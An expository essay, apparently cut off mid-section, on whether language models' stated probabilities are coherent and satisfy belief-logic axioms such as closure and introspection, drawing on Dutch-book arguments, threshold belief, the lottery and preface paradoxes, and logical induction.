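# Whether language models' stated probabilities satisfy logical closure and introspection

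## Credences, bets and the axioms of belief

When asked how probable a claim is, a language model usually replies with a number, such as 0.8. Two older bodies of theory bear on whether such numbers amount to degrees of belief. The first, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, concerns the odds at which a sensible person would bet. The second, the logic of belief, concerns what else consistent believers must believe, given the beliefs they already hold.

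In an invented example, a model assesses three claims in separate conversations. It gives a probability of 0.97 that the Danube flows through Budapest, 0.98 that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, and only 0.60 that the Danube flows through the capital of Hungary. The third claim follows from the first two, so it can be false only if at least one of them is false. On the model's own figures, the probability of that is at most 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The third answer should therefore have been at least 0.95, and a reader can work this out without knowing whether any of the claims is true.

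Real models do something similar on harder material. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used questions that require finding one fact in order to look up a second. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so a model's confidence in the whole should never exceed its confidence in the second step when it is given the first answer. For Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight model, it did exceed it on 31% of the questions when confidence was measured by how often the model repeated its answer. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) had earlier run a test with the exact form of the Danube case, taking only the cases in which a model accepted both A and "A implies B" and checking whether it accepted B. Larger models did somewhat better, though not consistently.

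The size of the problem depends heavily on the model. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate calls, he asked for the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. The last two sets of answers imply a value for the first. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the implied value by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, was three to five times as large as theirs on the log-odds scale that Potash mainly uses. So the best current models are close to consistent on items of this kind, and a gap like the one in the Danube case would be unusual for them.

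Logicians use "logical closure" to mean believing whatever follows logically from what one believes. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) applies the idea to language models in terms of probability. If a model gives high probability to P, and P implies Q, it must also give high probability to Q. Whether a model meets this condition depends on what counts as high and on how the probability is given, since a model can give one in more than one way.

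### What a model outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one (often at random, according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats the process. These probabilities are about how a text continues, and they can differ greatly from the probability that a claim is true.

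Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, give an example from SmolLM2-135M, a very small model. The probability of "airplane" as the next token was 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The ordering is right, since the word fits the first sentence and not the second. But 0.0055 is not a sensible measure of the model's confidence that a computer is not an airplane, because "airplane" competes with everything else a computer is not. Richardson and colleagues estimate that there were around 53 plausible continuations. When they rescaled the two figures to allow for this competition, they got 0.58 and 0.001.

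Getting a usable number therefore takes some procedure, or elicitation. There are three common ones.

The most direct way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for it. The model writes a number, its stated probability, in its reply. This works with any model that can follow an instruction, but the numbers tend to be coarse. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) collected 960 stated probabilities from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and found only eight distinct values, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70% of the answers.

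Another method is to ask a yes-or-no question and read the output layer before the model writes anything. The first-token probability is the probability of "yes" as the next token, usually divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" so that the two sum to one. Restricting the answer to two words removes most of the competition that spoils the airplane example. Li and colleagues added up the probabilities of each word's variants (capitalised, with a leading space) and found that "yes" and "no" together typically accounted for about 97% of the total probability.

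Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times, let it answer freely, and count the answers. Matta and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took each group's share of the answers as the model's confidence in that answer. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) offers a description of models that fits this method, in which a model is a mixture of views, each with its own probability, and no single view is the model's. As Matta and colleagues state, the method assumes that the variation among answers, which comes from the random choice of tokens, matches the model's uncertainty about the world. A model set to always pick the most likely token would give the same answer all 16 times, however uncertain it was.

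These readouts differ by more than noise. Li and colleagues write, "An LLM has no single probability for an answer." They gave Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair asking whether a label applied to a text and the other asking whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to one. With first-token probabilities, the sum was off by 0.293 on average and was usually too low. With stated probabilities, it was off by 0.122 on average, and the mean sum was slightly above one. The first-token readout gave "no" to both questions in 196 pairs. Stated probabilities gave "no" to both in 10 pairs and "yes" to both in 47.

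It is less clear which readout is best. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among repeated answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning roughly that it separated right answers from wrong ones better, but took about ten times as much computation. Earlier comparisons of stated and token-based confidence disagreed, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to differences in measurement, which can change which method does better even when the answers stay the same. It is also unclear where a stated number comes from. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers whether the number simply reports the token probabilities behind the answer or reflects a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

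When a model's probabilities violate logical closure, either its underlying opinions are inconsistent or the readout has distorted them, and the violation alone is not enough to tell which. A good score can also mislead. Matta and colleagues checked whether confidence in a two-step question equalled the product of the confidences in its steps, as probability theory requires. Stated probabilities missed by only 0.060, compared with 0.257 for confidence measured by the share of repeated answers. But nearly all the stated probabilities were close to 1, and a model that gives 1 for every answer passes this check automatically, because 1 times 1 is 1.

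### Fair prices and sure losses

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. The betting tradition defines a credence as the fair price of a bet. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise is worth p on average to someone whose credence in rain is p, so buying it at price x brings an expected gain of p − x. This gain is positive when x is below p and negative when x is above p. The fair price is p, where the person has no reason to prefer either side of the trade. Matta and colleagues define a model's confidence in an answer the same way, as the fair price of a contract that pays one dollar if the answer is correct.

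Suppose someone regards 0.60 as a fair price both for the rain ticket and for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not rain. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay 1, so the buyer loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. This is the simplest Dutch book, a set of bets at someone's own stated odds that loses them money however things turn out.

Prices for a claim and its negation that sum to less than one also expose the bettor to a certain loss, because the bookmaker can buy both bets instead of selling them. In tests by Li and colleagues, one of the labels was "entailment", which applies when one sentence follows from another. Measured by first-token probability, Qwen3.8-27B gave on average 0.11 to the claim that the label was entailment and 0.42 to the claim that it was not. At those prices, a bookmaker could buy both bets for 0.53 and collect 1.

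What goes wrong in these examples is a failure of coherence. A set of probabilities is coherent if some single probability distribution could have produced all of them. No distribution gives 0.60 to rain and 0.60 to its absence, and none gives 0.97, 0.98 and 0.60 to the three claims about the Danube. De Finetti proved that incoherence and exposure to a Dutch book always go together. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, has a compact modern statement of the result. Let q(φ) be the price of a ticket on claim φ, and let x(φ) be the number of tickets that an opponent buys, negative if the opponent sells. Let w(φ) be 1 if φ is true in a possible state of the world w, and 0 if it is false. The opponent's profit in w is then

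Σ x(φ) · (w(φ) − q(φ)),

summed over all the claims. A Dutch book is a choice of the numbers x(φ) that makes this profit positive in every possible w. De Finetti's theorem, for a finite set of claims, is that no such choice exists exactly when some probability distribution over the possible states gives each claim φ the probability q(φ).

The theorem guarantees that a book exists against the imagined model. The opponent sells the model tickets on the first two claims, for 0.97 and 0.98, and buys a ticket on the third for 0.60. This leaves the opponent 1.35 ahead before the bets are settled. If all three claims are true, the opponent pays out 2 and collects 1. If either of the first two is false, the opponent pays out at most 1. Either way, the net payout is at most 1, so the opponent keeps at least 0.35. If the model's third answer had been 0.95, the guaranteed profit would have been zero,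 which agrees with the bound worked out earlier.

The result is useful even if nobody places these bets. A sure loss is a sign that the probabilities contradict each other, and anyone who relies on them for decisions inherits the contradiction. Checking for a sure loss also doesn't require knowing what is true. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this to test forecasts of events that have not happened yet, by computing the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against them.

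The same feature is a limitation, because a model that answered 0.03, 0.98 and 0.03 to the Danube questions would be coherent but wrong about the river. Coherence also differs from calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Matta and colleagues point out that a model which is right 70% of the time, and which attaches 0.7 to every answer, is perfectly calibrated. But a user could not tell from its confidence which answers were more likely to be right, and if it attached 0.7 to two answers that exclude each other, it would be open to a Dutch book. A model could also state coherent and accurate probabilities and then ignore them when it had to act.

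Some philosophers doubt that these demands apply to language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out two reasons for doubt. The first is that it is unclear what a language model's credences would be. The second is that people contradict each other in the training data, so a model that captures what they write should be incoherent, and it seems unfair to fault it for that. The second argument has some force if the model's job is to reproduce text. It has much less if the job is to tell a user how probable something is, because the user wants an estimate about the world, where contradictory claims cannot both be true.

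### The logic of belief

The second body of theory uses a belief operator, B, instead of numbers. B turns a sentence into one about what an agent believes. If p is "it is raining", then Bp is "the agent believes that it is raining". The operator can also apply to its own results, so BBp is "the agent believes that it believes that it is raining". This makes the logic suitable for questions about introspection, which here means whether a model can say what its own probabilities are.

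The standard account of when Bp is true uses possible worlds, an idea that *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) traces to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. A possible world is one complete way things could be. An accessibility relation links each world to the worlds that the agent, in that world, considers possible. The agent believes p when p is true in every linked world. In the book's example, Alice and Bob have agreed to meet at noon. Alice can tell that she will be on time but has no idea about Bob, so she considers two worlds possible, one in which both arrive on time and one in which only she does. She believes that she will be on time, because that is true in both worlds, but she believes neither that Bob will be on time nor that he won't, because each is true in only one.

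Five axioms of belief matter for what follows. Each except the first holds only if the accessibility relation has a particular property.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | If you believe "p implies q" and believe p, you believe q | None |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | You do not believe both a claim and its negation | Serial: from every world, at least one world is accessible |
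| T | Bp → p | Whatever you believe is true | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| 4 | Bp → BBp | If you believe p, you believe that you believe p | Transitive: if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
| 5 | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | If you do not believe p, you believe that you do not believe p | Euclidean: if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v |

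K needs no condition because it follows from the definition of belief. If "p implies q" and p are both true in every world the agent considers possible, then q is true in all of them. For example, "the Danube flows through Budapest" implies "if Budapest is the capital of Hungary, the Danube flows through the capital of Hungary". By K, an agent that believes this conditional and believes that Budapest is the capital of Hungary must also believe that the Danube flows through the capital of Hungary.

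D requires an agent to consider at least one world possible. If it considered none possible, every sentence would be true "in all the worlds it considers possible", and the agent would believe everything, contradictions included.

The condition for T is that the agent never rules out the actual world. If the actual world is among those the agent considers possible, anything true in all of them is actually true.

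Axiom 4, or positive introspection, follows from transitivity. Suppose it failed at a world w, so that the agent believes p there but does not believe that it believes p. Then the agent does not believe p at some world v accessible from w, so p is false at some world u accessible from v. By transitivity u is also accessible from w, which contradicts the assumption that the agent believes p at w. Axiom 5, or negative introspection, follows from the Euclidean condition. If the agent does not believe p at w, then p is false at some world u accessible from w. The Euclidean condition makes u accessible from every world accessible from w, so the agent does not believe p at any of those worlds, and therefore believes at w that it does not believe p.

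Logicians usually require T for knowledge but not for belief. Someone whose car has been stolen can believe that it is where they left it, but they cannot know it. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, describe belief as defeasible for this reason, and follow the usual practice of dropping T while keeping the two introspection axioms. Replacing T with D gives KD45, the usual logic of belief. In KD45, at any given world there is a non-empty set of worlds that the agent takes seriously, and each of these is accessible from itself and from all the others. The actual world may lie outside the set, and then the agent can be wrong. Because T holds in every world in the set, a KD45 agent always believes that its own beliefs are true, even when some of them are false.

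All of the axioms are open to dispute, even for people. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues mention a pupil who cannot answer a question at first but works it out after asking a few questions of his own. He seems to have known the answer all along without knowing that he knew it, which goes against axiom 4 for knowledge. They consider axiom 5 the most debatable. For example, someone who has never heard of Moore's paradox does not know what it is and is unaware of not knowing.

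The standard systems pair K with necessitation, a rule by which the agent believes every theorem of the logic. Together they make the agent logically omniscient, meaning that it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, however many steps the derivation takes. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of the day of the week on July 26, 5018. An omniscient agent that knew today's date, today's weekday and the rules for leap years would already know the answer, while most people would need a few minutes and a piece of paper to work it out. Cryptography depends on eavesdroppers not being omniscient, since one may have a large number and still be unable to find its prime factors in a reasonable time. No person or machine is logically omniscient, so a failure of closure is more significant when the missing inference is short, as in the Danube case, where it is a single step.

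The axioms apply to belief as something an agent either has or lacks, but a language model produces probabilities, here 0.97, 0.98 and 0.60. Testing whether a model satisfies K or 4 therefore requires a rule that turns numbers into beliefs. An obvious rule, which *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) studies in detail, is to count a claim as believed when its credence exceeds a fixed threshold. Whether the model violates closure then depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the imagined model believes both premises about the Danube but not the conclusion, so it violates closure. With a threshold of 0.5, it believes all three claims and there is no violation, although it still loses 0.35 on the opponent's three bets.

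## What K, T and 4 require when belief means willingness to bet

The invented answers about the Danube violate K at a threshold of 0.9 and are also incoherent. These are separate faults, because an agent can take all its credences from a single probability distribution, which rules out a Dutch book against it, and still believe a claim φ and "φ implies ψ" without believing ψ. Van Eijck and Renne worked out which axioms such an agent must obey, building on results Wolfgang Lenzen published in 1980.

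### Belief as a bet at fixed odds

In their definition, an agent believes φ with threshold c when P(φ) > c, where P(φ) is its credence in φ. To connect this with betting, write c as a fraction p/q. Suppose the agent pays p dollars for a ticket that returns q dollars if φ is true and nothing otherwise. It gains q − p with probability P(φ) and loses p with probability 1 − P(φ), so its expected gain is

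(q − p) · P(φ) − p · (1 − P(φ)) = q · P(φ) − p.

The expected profit is positive exactly when P(φ) is greater than p/q. With c = 0.9, believing a claim means expecting a profit from staking 9 dollars to get back 10 if it is true. At a credence of exactly 0.9, the expected profit is zero, so the agent has no reason to bet.

Philosophers call the general idea the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* also describes the proposal that an agent should believe whatever it considers more likely true than false. The two proposals agree when the threshold c is 1/2. Van Eijck and Renne concentrate on thresholds of 1/2 and above because lower ones give odd results. With a threshold of 0.4, someone who thought rain and no rain equally likely would believe both that it will rain and that it won't.

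Their framework adds probabilities to the possible worlds of belief logic. There are finitely many worlds, each with a positive weight, grouped into cells of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent's credence in φ at a world is the total weight of the worlds in that cell where φ is true, divided by the weight of the whole cell. In one example, three horses run a race, and the worlds in which horses 1, 2 and 3 win have weights 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. If all three worlds are in one cell, the agent's credence that horse 1 or horse 3 wins is 4/6. The agent is certain of φ, written Cert φ, when its credence in φ is 1.

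### Where K fails

Van Eijck and Renne's counterexample to K works at every threshold c. Horse 2 wins with probability c, and the other two horses share the rest equally. With c = 0.9, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. "If horse 1 does not win, horse 2 does" is equivalent to "horse 1 or horse 2 wins", so its credence is 0.95. "Horse 1 does not win" also has a credence of 0.95. The agent believes both, so by K it should believe that horse 2 wins. But its credence in that is exactly 0.90, which does not exceed the threshold.

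Staking 9 dollars to get back 10 has an expected profit of 50 cents on either premise and nothing on the conclusion. The failure also occurs when the conclusion's probability is below the threshold rather than exactly at it. With weights of 0.06, 0.88 and 0.06, both premises are still good bets, but a bet on horse 2 loses 20 cents on average. The gap between the probabilities of the premises and the conclusion can be much wider at lower thresholds. Van Eijck's *Varieties of Belief and Probability* uses three equally likely worlds in which φ and "φ implies ψ" each have probability 2/3 but ψ has only 1/3. At c = 1/2, the agent believes both premises and also believes that the conclusion is false.

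Nobody can make a Dutch book against these agents. Each of their premises has some chance of being false, and those chances add up. The Danube answers are different because the conclusion's probability fell far below 0.95, the numerical bound that replaces K in that case.

K holds when the agent is certain of the implication. If Cert(φ → ψ), then ψ is true in every world of the cell where φ is true, so P(ψ) is at least P(φ), and ψ passes any threshold that φ passes. Similarly, an agent that is certain of φ and believes ψ also believes "φ and ψ", because conjoining ψ with a claim that is certain does not lower the probability. K holds without restriction for certainty.

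A coherent bettor always meets the condition in *Deductive Closure Training*, which concerns only what follows from a single claim. The test in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* starts from two accepted claims, one of which is the implication. A coherent model could fail that test if accepting a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold.

### The lottery and the preface

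The missing principle is closure under conjunction, the rule that an agent that believes two claims separately also believes them together. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* that an agent with threshold beliefs always believes the consequences of any single belief. Threshold belief therefore satisfies full logical closure exactly when it is closed under conjunction.

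Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows why a credence threshold for belief is hard to combine with closure under conjunction. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999. If the threshold is 0.99, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose. If its beliefs were closed under conjunction, it would also believe that all the tickets will lose, while being certain that one will win. The same problem arises for any threshold below 1 if the lottery has enough tickets.

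David Makinson's preface paradox has a less artificial setup. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and says so in the preface. Suppose the book has 300 statements, the author has a credence of 0.99 in each, and errors are independent. The probability that all the statements are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. At a threshold of 0.9, the author believes every statement and also believes that at least one is false. A language model that gives a probability of 0.99 for each of its answers to 300 factual questions is in the same position, since those probabilities imply about three errors on average.

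Kyburg's answer was to give up closure under conjunction. A good argument for this is van Eijck and Renne's observation that a conjunction of independent claims is less probable than either claim unless one is certain or impossible, so it can miss a threshold that both claims pass. But the author is then left with beliefs that cannot all be true. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* counts the loss of closure and the risk of inconsistent beliefs as two serious drawbacks of the threshold view. In a follow-up paper, *Update, Probability, Knowledge and Belief*, van Eijck and Renne put "solved" in quotation marks when they describe this response to the lottery puzzle.

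Another problem is that the agent can lose a belief by learning something it already believed. Suppose three horses have equal chances of winning and belief requires a credence above 1/2. The agent believes that horse 1 will lose and that horse 2 will lose, each with a credence of 2/3. When it learns that horse 1 has lost, its credence that horse 2 will lose falls to 1/2, so it gives up that belief. Hannes Leitgeb, who defends closure under conjunction, has raised this kind of problem under the name "the review paradox".

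Leitgeb's own proposal, the stability theory of belief, ties belief to stably high probability. In a simple version, a claim is stable if its probability would stay above 1/2 after the agent learned anything compatible with the claim. The agent believes one stable claim and everything that follows from it, so its beliefs are closed under logic.

Checking stability is easier than the definition suggests. The most damaging thing the agent could learn about φ, short of learning that it is false, is that either one particular φ-world is actual or φ is false. The claim survives if that one world is more probable than all the worlds where φ is false put together. So φ is stable when every φ-world passes this comparison. Flaminio and colleagues proved that threshold beliefs are closed under logic in just these cases, where every world compatible with the agent's strongest belief outweighs everything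 that the belief rules out. (They assume that every world has some probability and that the threshold is above 1/2.)

In the race with weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, "horse 2 wins" is stable, since its weight of 0.90 is more than the other two horses' combined 0.10. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.89 therefore restores K. The agent then believes exactly the claims that are true if horse 2 wins.

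But the condition becomes very demanding when there are many possibilities. Flaminio and colleagues show that if the strongest belief leaves n worlds open, its probability must be greater than n/(n + 1). This threshold is 0.5 for one world, about 0.91 for ten and about 0.999 for a thousand. In the lottery, no ticket outweighs any other, so the agent does not believe of any ticket that it will lose. Yet the agent would profit on average from betting that a given ticket will lose, even if it had to stake 99 dollars to get back 100. Belief in Leitgeb's sense is therefore no longer the same as willingness to bet at fixed odds.

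The preface case is worse, because an author who distinguishes every combination of true and false statements believes none of the 300 statements individually. Apart from what is certain, the strongest stable claim is that at least one of them is true. If the author considers only whether a single statement is true or false, that statement is stable, because 0.99 is more than 0.01. Leitgeb accepts that what an agent believes depends on how it divides up the possibilities. The theory is therefore difficult to apply to a language model that answers one question at a time, since its answers do not settle which division to use. A tester who fixes a threshold of 0.9 for all questions in advance is using Kyburg's notion of belief, and should not expect K to hold.

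Another option is to drop belief and keep only the probabilities, a view Van Eijck attributes to the probability theorist Richard Jeffrey. Van Eijck doesn't share it, but one of his examples shows how much information a threshold loses. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it misses 10% of cases and gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy people. Before anyone takes the test, the probability of being healthy and testing negative is 0.792. At a threshold of 1/2, a person therefore believes exactly the claims that are true in that case. These beliefs don't show that being healthy with a positive result (probability 0.198) is more likely than being ill with one (0.009). After a positive result, the person could not work out from them alone that illness is the less likely explanation, with a probability of 1 in 23. This is a strong reason to check language models' probabilities directly,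 since the models supply them anyway.

### False beliefs and false certainties

T requires that whatever the agent believes be true. Threshold belief violates it in the race with weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. If horse 1 wins, the agent's belief that it would not win was false, but both the belief and the bet were reasonable at a credence of 0.95. An agent that believed only what could not turn out false would have to refuse every bet it might lose.

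Certainty does satisfy T in van Eijck and Renne's framework, because they assume that every world has a positive weight. The actual world is always in its own cell, so a claim that is false there must have a credence below 1. Lenzen did not make this assumption for his similar notion of conviction (*Überzeugung*), so an agent can be convinced of something false if it gives the actual world a probability of zero. Van Eijck and Renne describe their choice as a personal preference and say that switching between the two is technically trivial.

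The choice matters for language models because a model can easily write "100%" next to a false claim. Coherence allows this. Someone with a credence of 1 in a false claim regards a dollar as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The buyer loses the dollar if the claim is false and breaks even if it is true. This is a poor purchase, but it is not a Dutch book, because the loss is not guaranteed. So coherence alone does not guarantee T for certainty, which also requires an assumption about how the agent's credences relate to the actual world.

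### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Axioms 4 and 5 both hold in the framework, at every threshold. They follow from the stronger principle that what the agent believes, it is certain that it believes:

Bφ → Cert Bφ.

Suppose the agent believes φ at world w, so that P(φ) > c there. The agent's credence in φ at a world is the weight of the φ-worlds in that world's cell divided by the weight of the cell, so it is the same at every world in the cell. The agent therefore believes φ throughout the cell, and "the agent believes φ" has probability 1 there. Since c is less than 1, the agent also believes that it believes φ, which is axiom 4. The derivation of axiom 5 is the same, except that it starts from P(φ) ≤ c.

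In the horse race, the agent's credence that horse 1 will lose is 0.95 in all three worlds, including the one where horse 1 wins, because the result doesn't affect what the agent thinks beforehand. Its credence that it believes horse 1 will lose is therefore 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.05 = 1.

The proof does not use bets; it assumes that an agent's probabilities are the same in all the worlds it cannot tell apart. This assumption leaves no room for uncertainty about one's own credence, so a coherent agent with such uncertainty could violate either axiom. A language model that misreports its own probabilities therefore does not fit the assumption, but those probabilities may still be coherent.

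### Principles beyond the named axioms

A coherent bettor does meet the remaining requirements on van Eijck and Renne's list. It believes whatever it is certain of, believes logical truths (probability 1), and does not believe contradictions (probability 0). At thresholds of 1/2 and above it satisfies D, since a claim and its negation cannot both have a probability above 1/2. Qwen3.8-27B violated D whenever its stated probabilities implied "yes" to both questions in one of Li and colleagues' opposite pairs.

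An agent can satisfy all the requirements so far and still have beliefs that no coherent bettor could have. Suppose seven horses, a to g, are in a race. For each of the trios abc, cde, afe, agd, cgf, egb and bdf, the agent believes that one of the three horses will win. It also believes whatever follows from any one of these beliefs, and nothing more. Any two trios have a horse in common, so no two of the beliefs contradict each other.

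A coherent bettor could not hold these beliefs, because each horse is in exactly three trios. The probabilities of the seven trios must therefore add up to 3, an average of 3/7, and the seven groups of four horses left outside them must average 4/7. But the agent believes that each trio contains the winner and does not believe this of any group of four. Every trio would then have to be more probable than every group of four, which is impossible at any threshold. If the threshold were 1/2, a bookmaker could sell the agent a one-dollar ticket on each trio for 50 cents, taking in $3.50 and paying out $3 whichever horse won. Van Eijck and Renne take the trios from the Fano plane, a geometry with seven points and seven lines. A language model tested with yes-or-no questions could pass every check for the named axioms and still give answers that no probability distribution fits.

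Ruling out such cases at c = 1/2 requires a further principle, from a theorem by the logician Dana Scott. Take two lists of m claims each, and suppose that in every world the agent considers possible, at least as many claims are true on the second list as on the first. If the agent believes one claim on the first list and gives every other claim on it a probability of at least 1/2, it must believe some claim on the second. This is because the probabilities on the first list add up to more than m/2, so those on the second do too, and at least one must exceed 1/2. When the first list places the winner in each of the seven trios, and the second in each of the groups of four outside them, the principle requires the agent to believe at least one of the claims about a group of four.

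Lenzen proved that the axioms for c = 1/2 are complete once they include this principle, meaning that they are enough to derive every principle that can be stated in terms of certainty and belief alone and that holds for all probability distributions. Van Eijck and Renne modernized the proof.

Van Eijck and Renne left the question open for thresholds above 1/2, where Scott's principle no longer holds in this form. They suggested some principles to start from. One is a weaker form of Scott's principle that applies only if the agent believes every claim on the first list. It holds at all thresholds above 1/2. Others depend on the threshold. At c = 0.9, for example, suppose nine mutually exclusive claims each have a probability of at least 0.1. If a tenth claim is possible and excludes all nine, the agent must believe that one of the ten is true, because their total probability is more than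 0.9. Van Eijck and Renne showed that principles of this kind are valid but not that they are sufficient.

Later work has proved completeness for related systems. *A Probabilistic Semantics for Belief Logic* (He and Liu, 2021) gives a complete system in which believing a claim means giving it a probability at or above a threshold. This may not settle van Eijck and Renne's question, because they require the probability to exceed the threshold, which changes which principles hold. At c = 1/2, someone who gives a claim and its negation 0.5 each believes both on He and Liu's definition and neither on van Eijck and Renne's. *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (2026) has a completeness result for high thresholds, but it concerns knowing the value of something, such as a password, rather than believing a claim. Completeness is also easier to prove in a richer language. *Complete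 Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces* gives a complete system with a separate operator for "probability at least r" for every rational number r between 0 and 1, so its formulas can state how probabilities add up.

For the named axioms, the open question makes no difference. The table below assumes a threshold of at least 1/2 and below 1.

| Axiom | Must a coherent bettor satisfy it? | Does a violation count against a language model? |
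|---|---|---|
| K, for threshold belief | No | Only if the credence in the conclusion is lower than the credences in the premises allow |
| K, when the agent is certain of the implication | Yes | Yes, as incoherence |
| K, for certainty | Yes | Yes, as incoherence |
| D, for threshold belief | Yes | Yes, as incoherence |
| T, for threshold belief | No | Not by itself, since a well-calibrated agent has some false beliefs |
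| T, for certainty | Only if it gives the actual world a positive probability | Yes, as an error about the world |
| 4, for threshold belief | Only if it is certain of its own credences | Yes, as a failure of introspection |
| 5, for threshold belief | Only if it is certain of its own credences | Yes, as a failure of introspection |

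## How much coherence a reasoner with limited computation can have

A coherent bettor must give every logical truth a probability of 1, including truths that nobody has proved yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The rules of arithmetic determine whether this claim is true, so a coherent bettor must give it a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who hasn't done the calculation would naturally say about 10%, which is incoherent.

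A bookmaker who knows a digit of π can make a Dutch book against anyone who gives each possible value a 10% probability. If the digit is 7, the bookmaker pays the bettor 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 7. The bookmaker collects the dollar in every possible world, because π has the same digits in all of them. The philosopher Ellery Eells complained in 1990 that this makes de Finetti's standard implausibly strong, since the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the bettor does not.

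No computer program can meet the standard of coherence for all of arithmetic, because no program can reliably separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. If the claims only combine simple ones using "and", "or" and "not", the task is finite but still hard. Deciding whether a list of probabilities for such claims is coherent is NP-complete, a result Dragonevskiy takes from Georgakopoulos and colleagues (1988) and Pitowsky (1991). NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, and no known method solves them quickly in every case.

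Checking whether a list of probabilities is coherent is hard even when every probability is 1. The list is then coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together, and deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. With 100 simple claims, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. The three claims about the Danube have only eight, so limited computation is no excuse for a model that gives them incoherent probabilities.

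### Logics for agents that miss consequences

Logicians have known about the problem of logical omniscience for decades and have several ways of describing agents that are not omniscient. Halpern and Pucella compare four in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. The simplest lists the sentences the agent knows, with no rule connecting them. Another adds awareness, so that the agent knows a sentence if the agent is aware of it and it is true in every world the agent considers possible. An agent that had never thought about "the capital of Hungary" could then miss the conclusion about the Danube.

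The impossible-worlds approach keeps the definition of knowledge but relaxes the notion of a world. The agent may consider possible a world in which the Danube flows through Budapest and Budapest is the capital, but the Danube does not flow through the capital. In the last approach, algorithmic knowledge, the agent has a procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "?" for each sentence, and it knows the sentences that get a "yes". Of the four approaches, this is the closest to a language model answering questions.

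For any finite list of sentences, each of these approaches can describe an agent that knows exactly those sentences, so no axiom about knowledge has to hold, including K, 4 and 5. Halpern and Pucella show that the approaches differ once the agent must consider at least one world possible, which it must do to have probabilities. An agent in the awareness approach then cannot know sentences that contradict each other, because they would all have to be true in some genuine world, but an agent that considers only impossible worlds still can.

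These logics can describe a reasoner that has not worked out the digit of π, but they give no guidance on what probability it should assign.

### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* proposes a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It weakens de Finetti's condition so that it rules out only the betting strategies that someone with limited computing time could find.

On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) at which it will buy or sell a ticket worth a dollar if the sentence φ is true. This price is also its credence in φ. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually publishes results. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

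A trader chooses how many tickets to buy or sell based on the prices so far. It must compute its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. Its trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling as a price passes 50 cents.

Some tickets never pay out because the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the theorem prover has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and plausible worlds, these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

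Suppose a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked less than $50 before then. After that, every ticket it holds is worth a dollar in all plausible worlds, and it gains 50 cents more each day without end.

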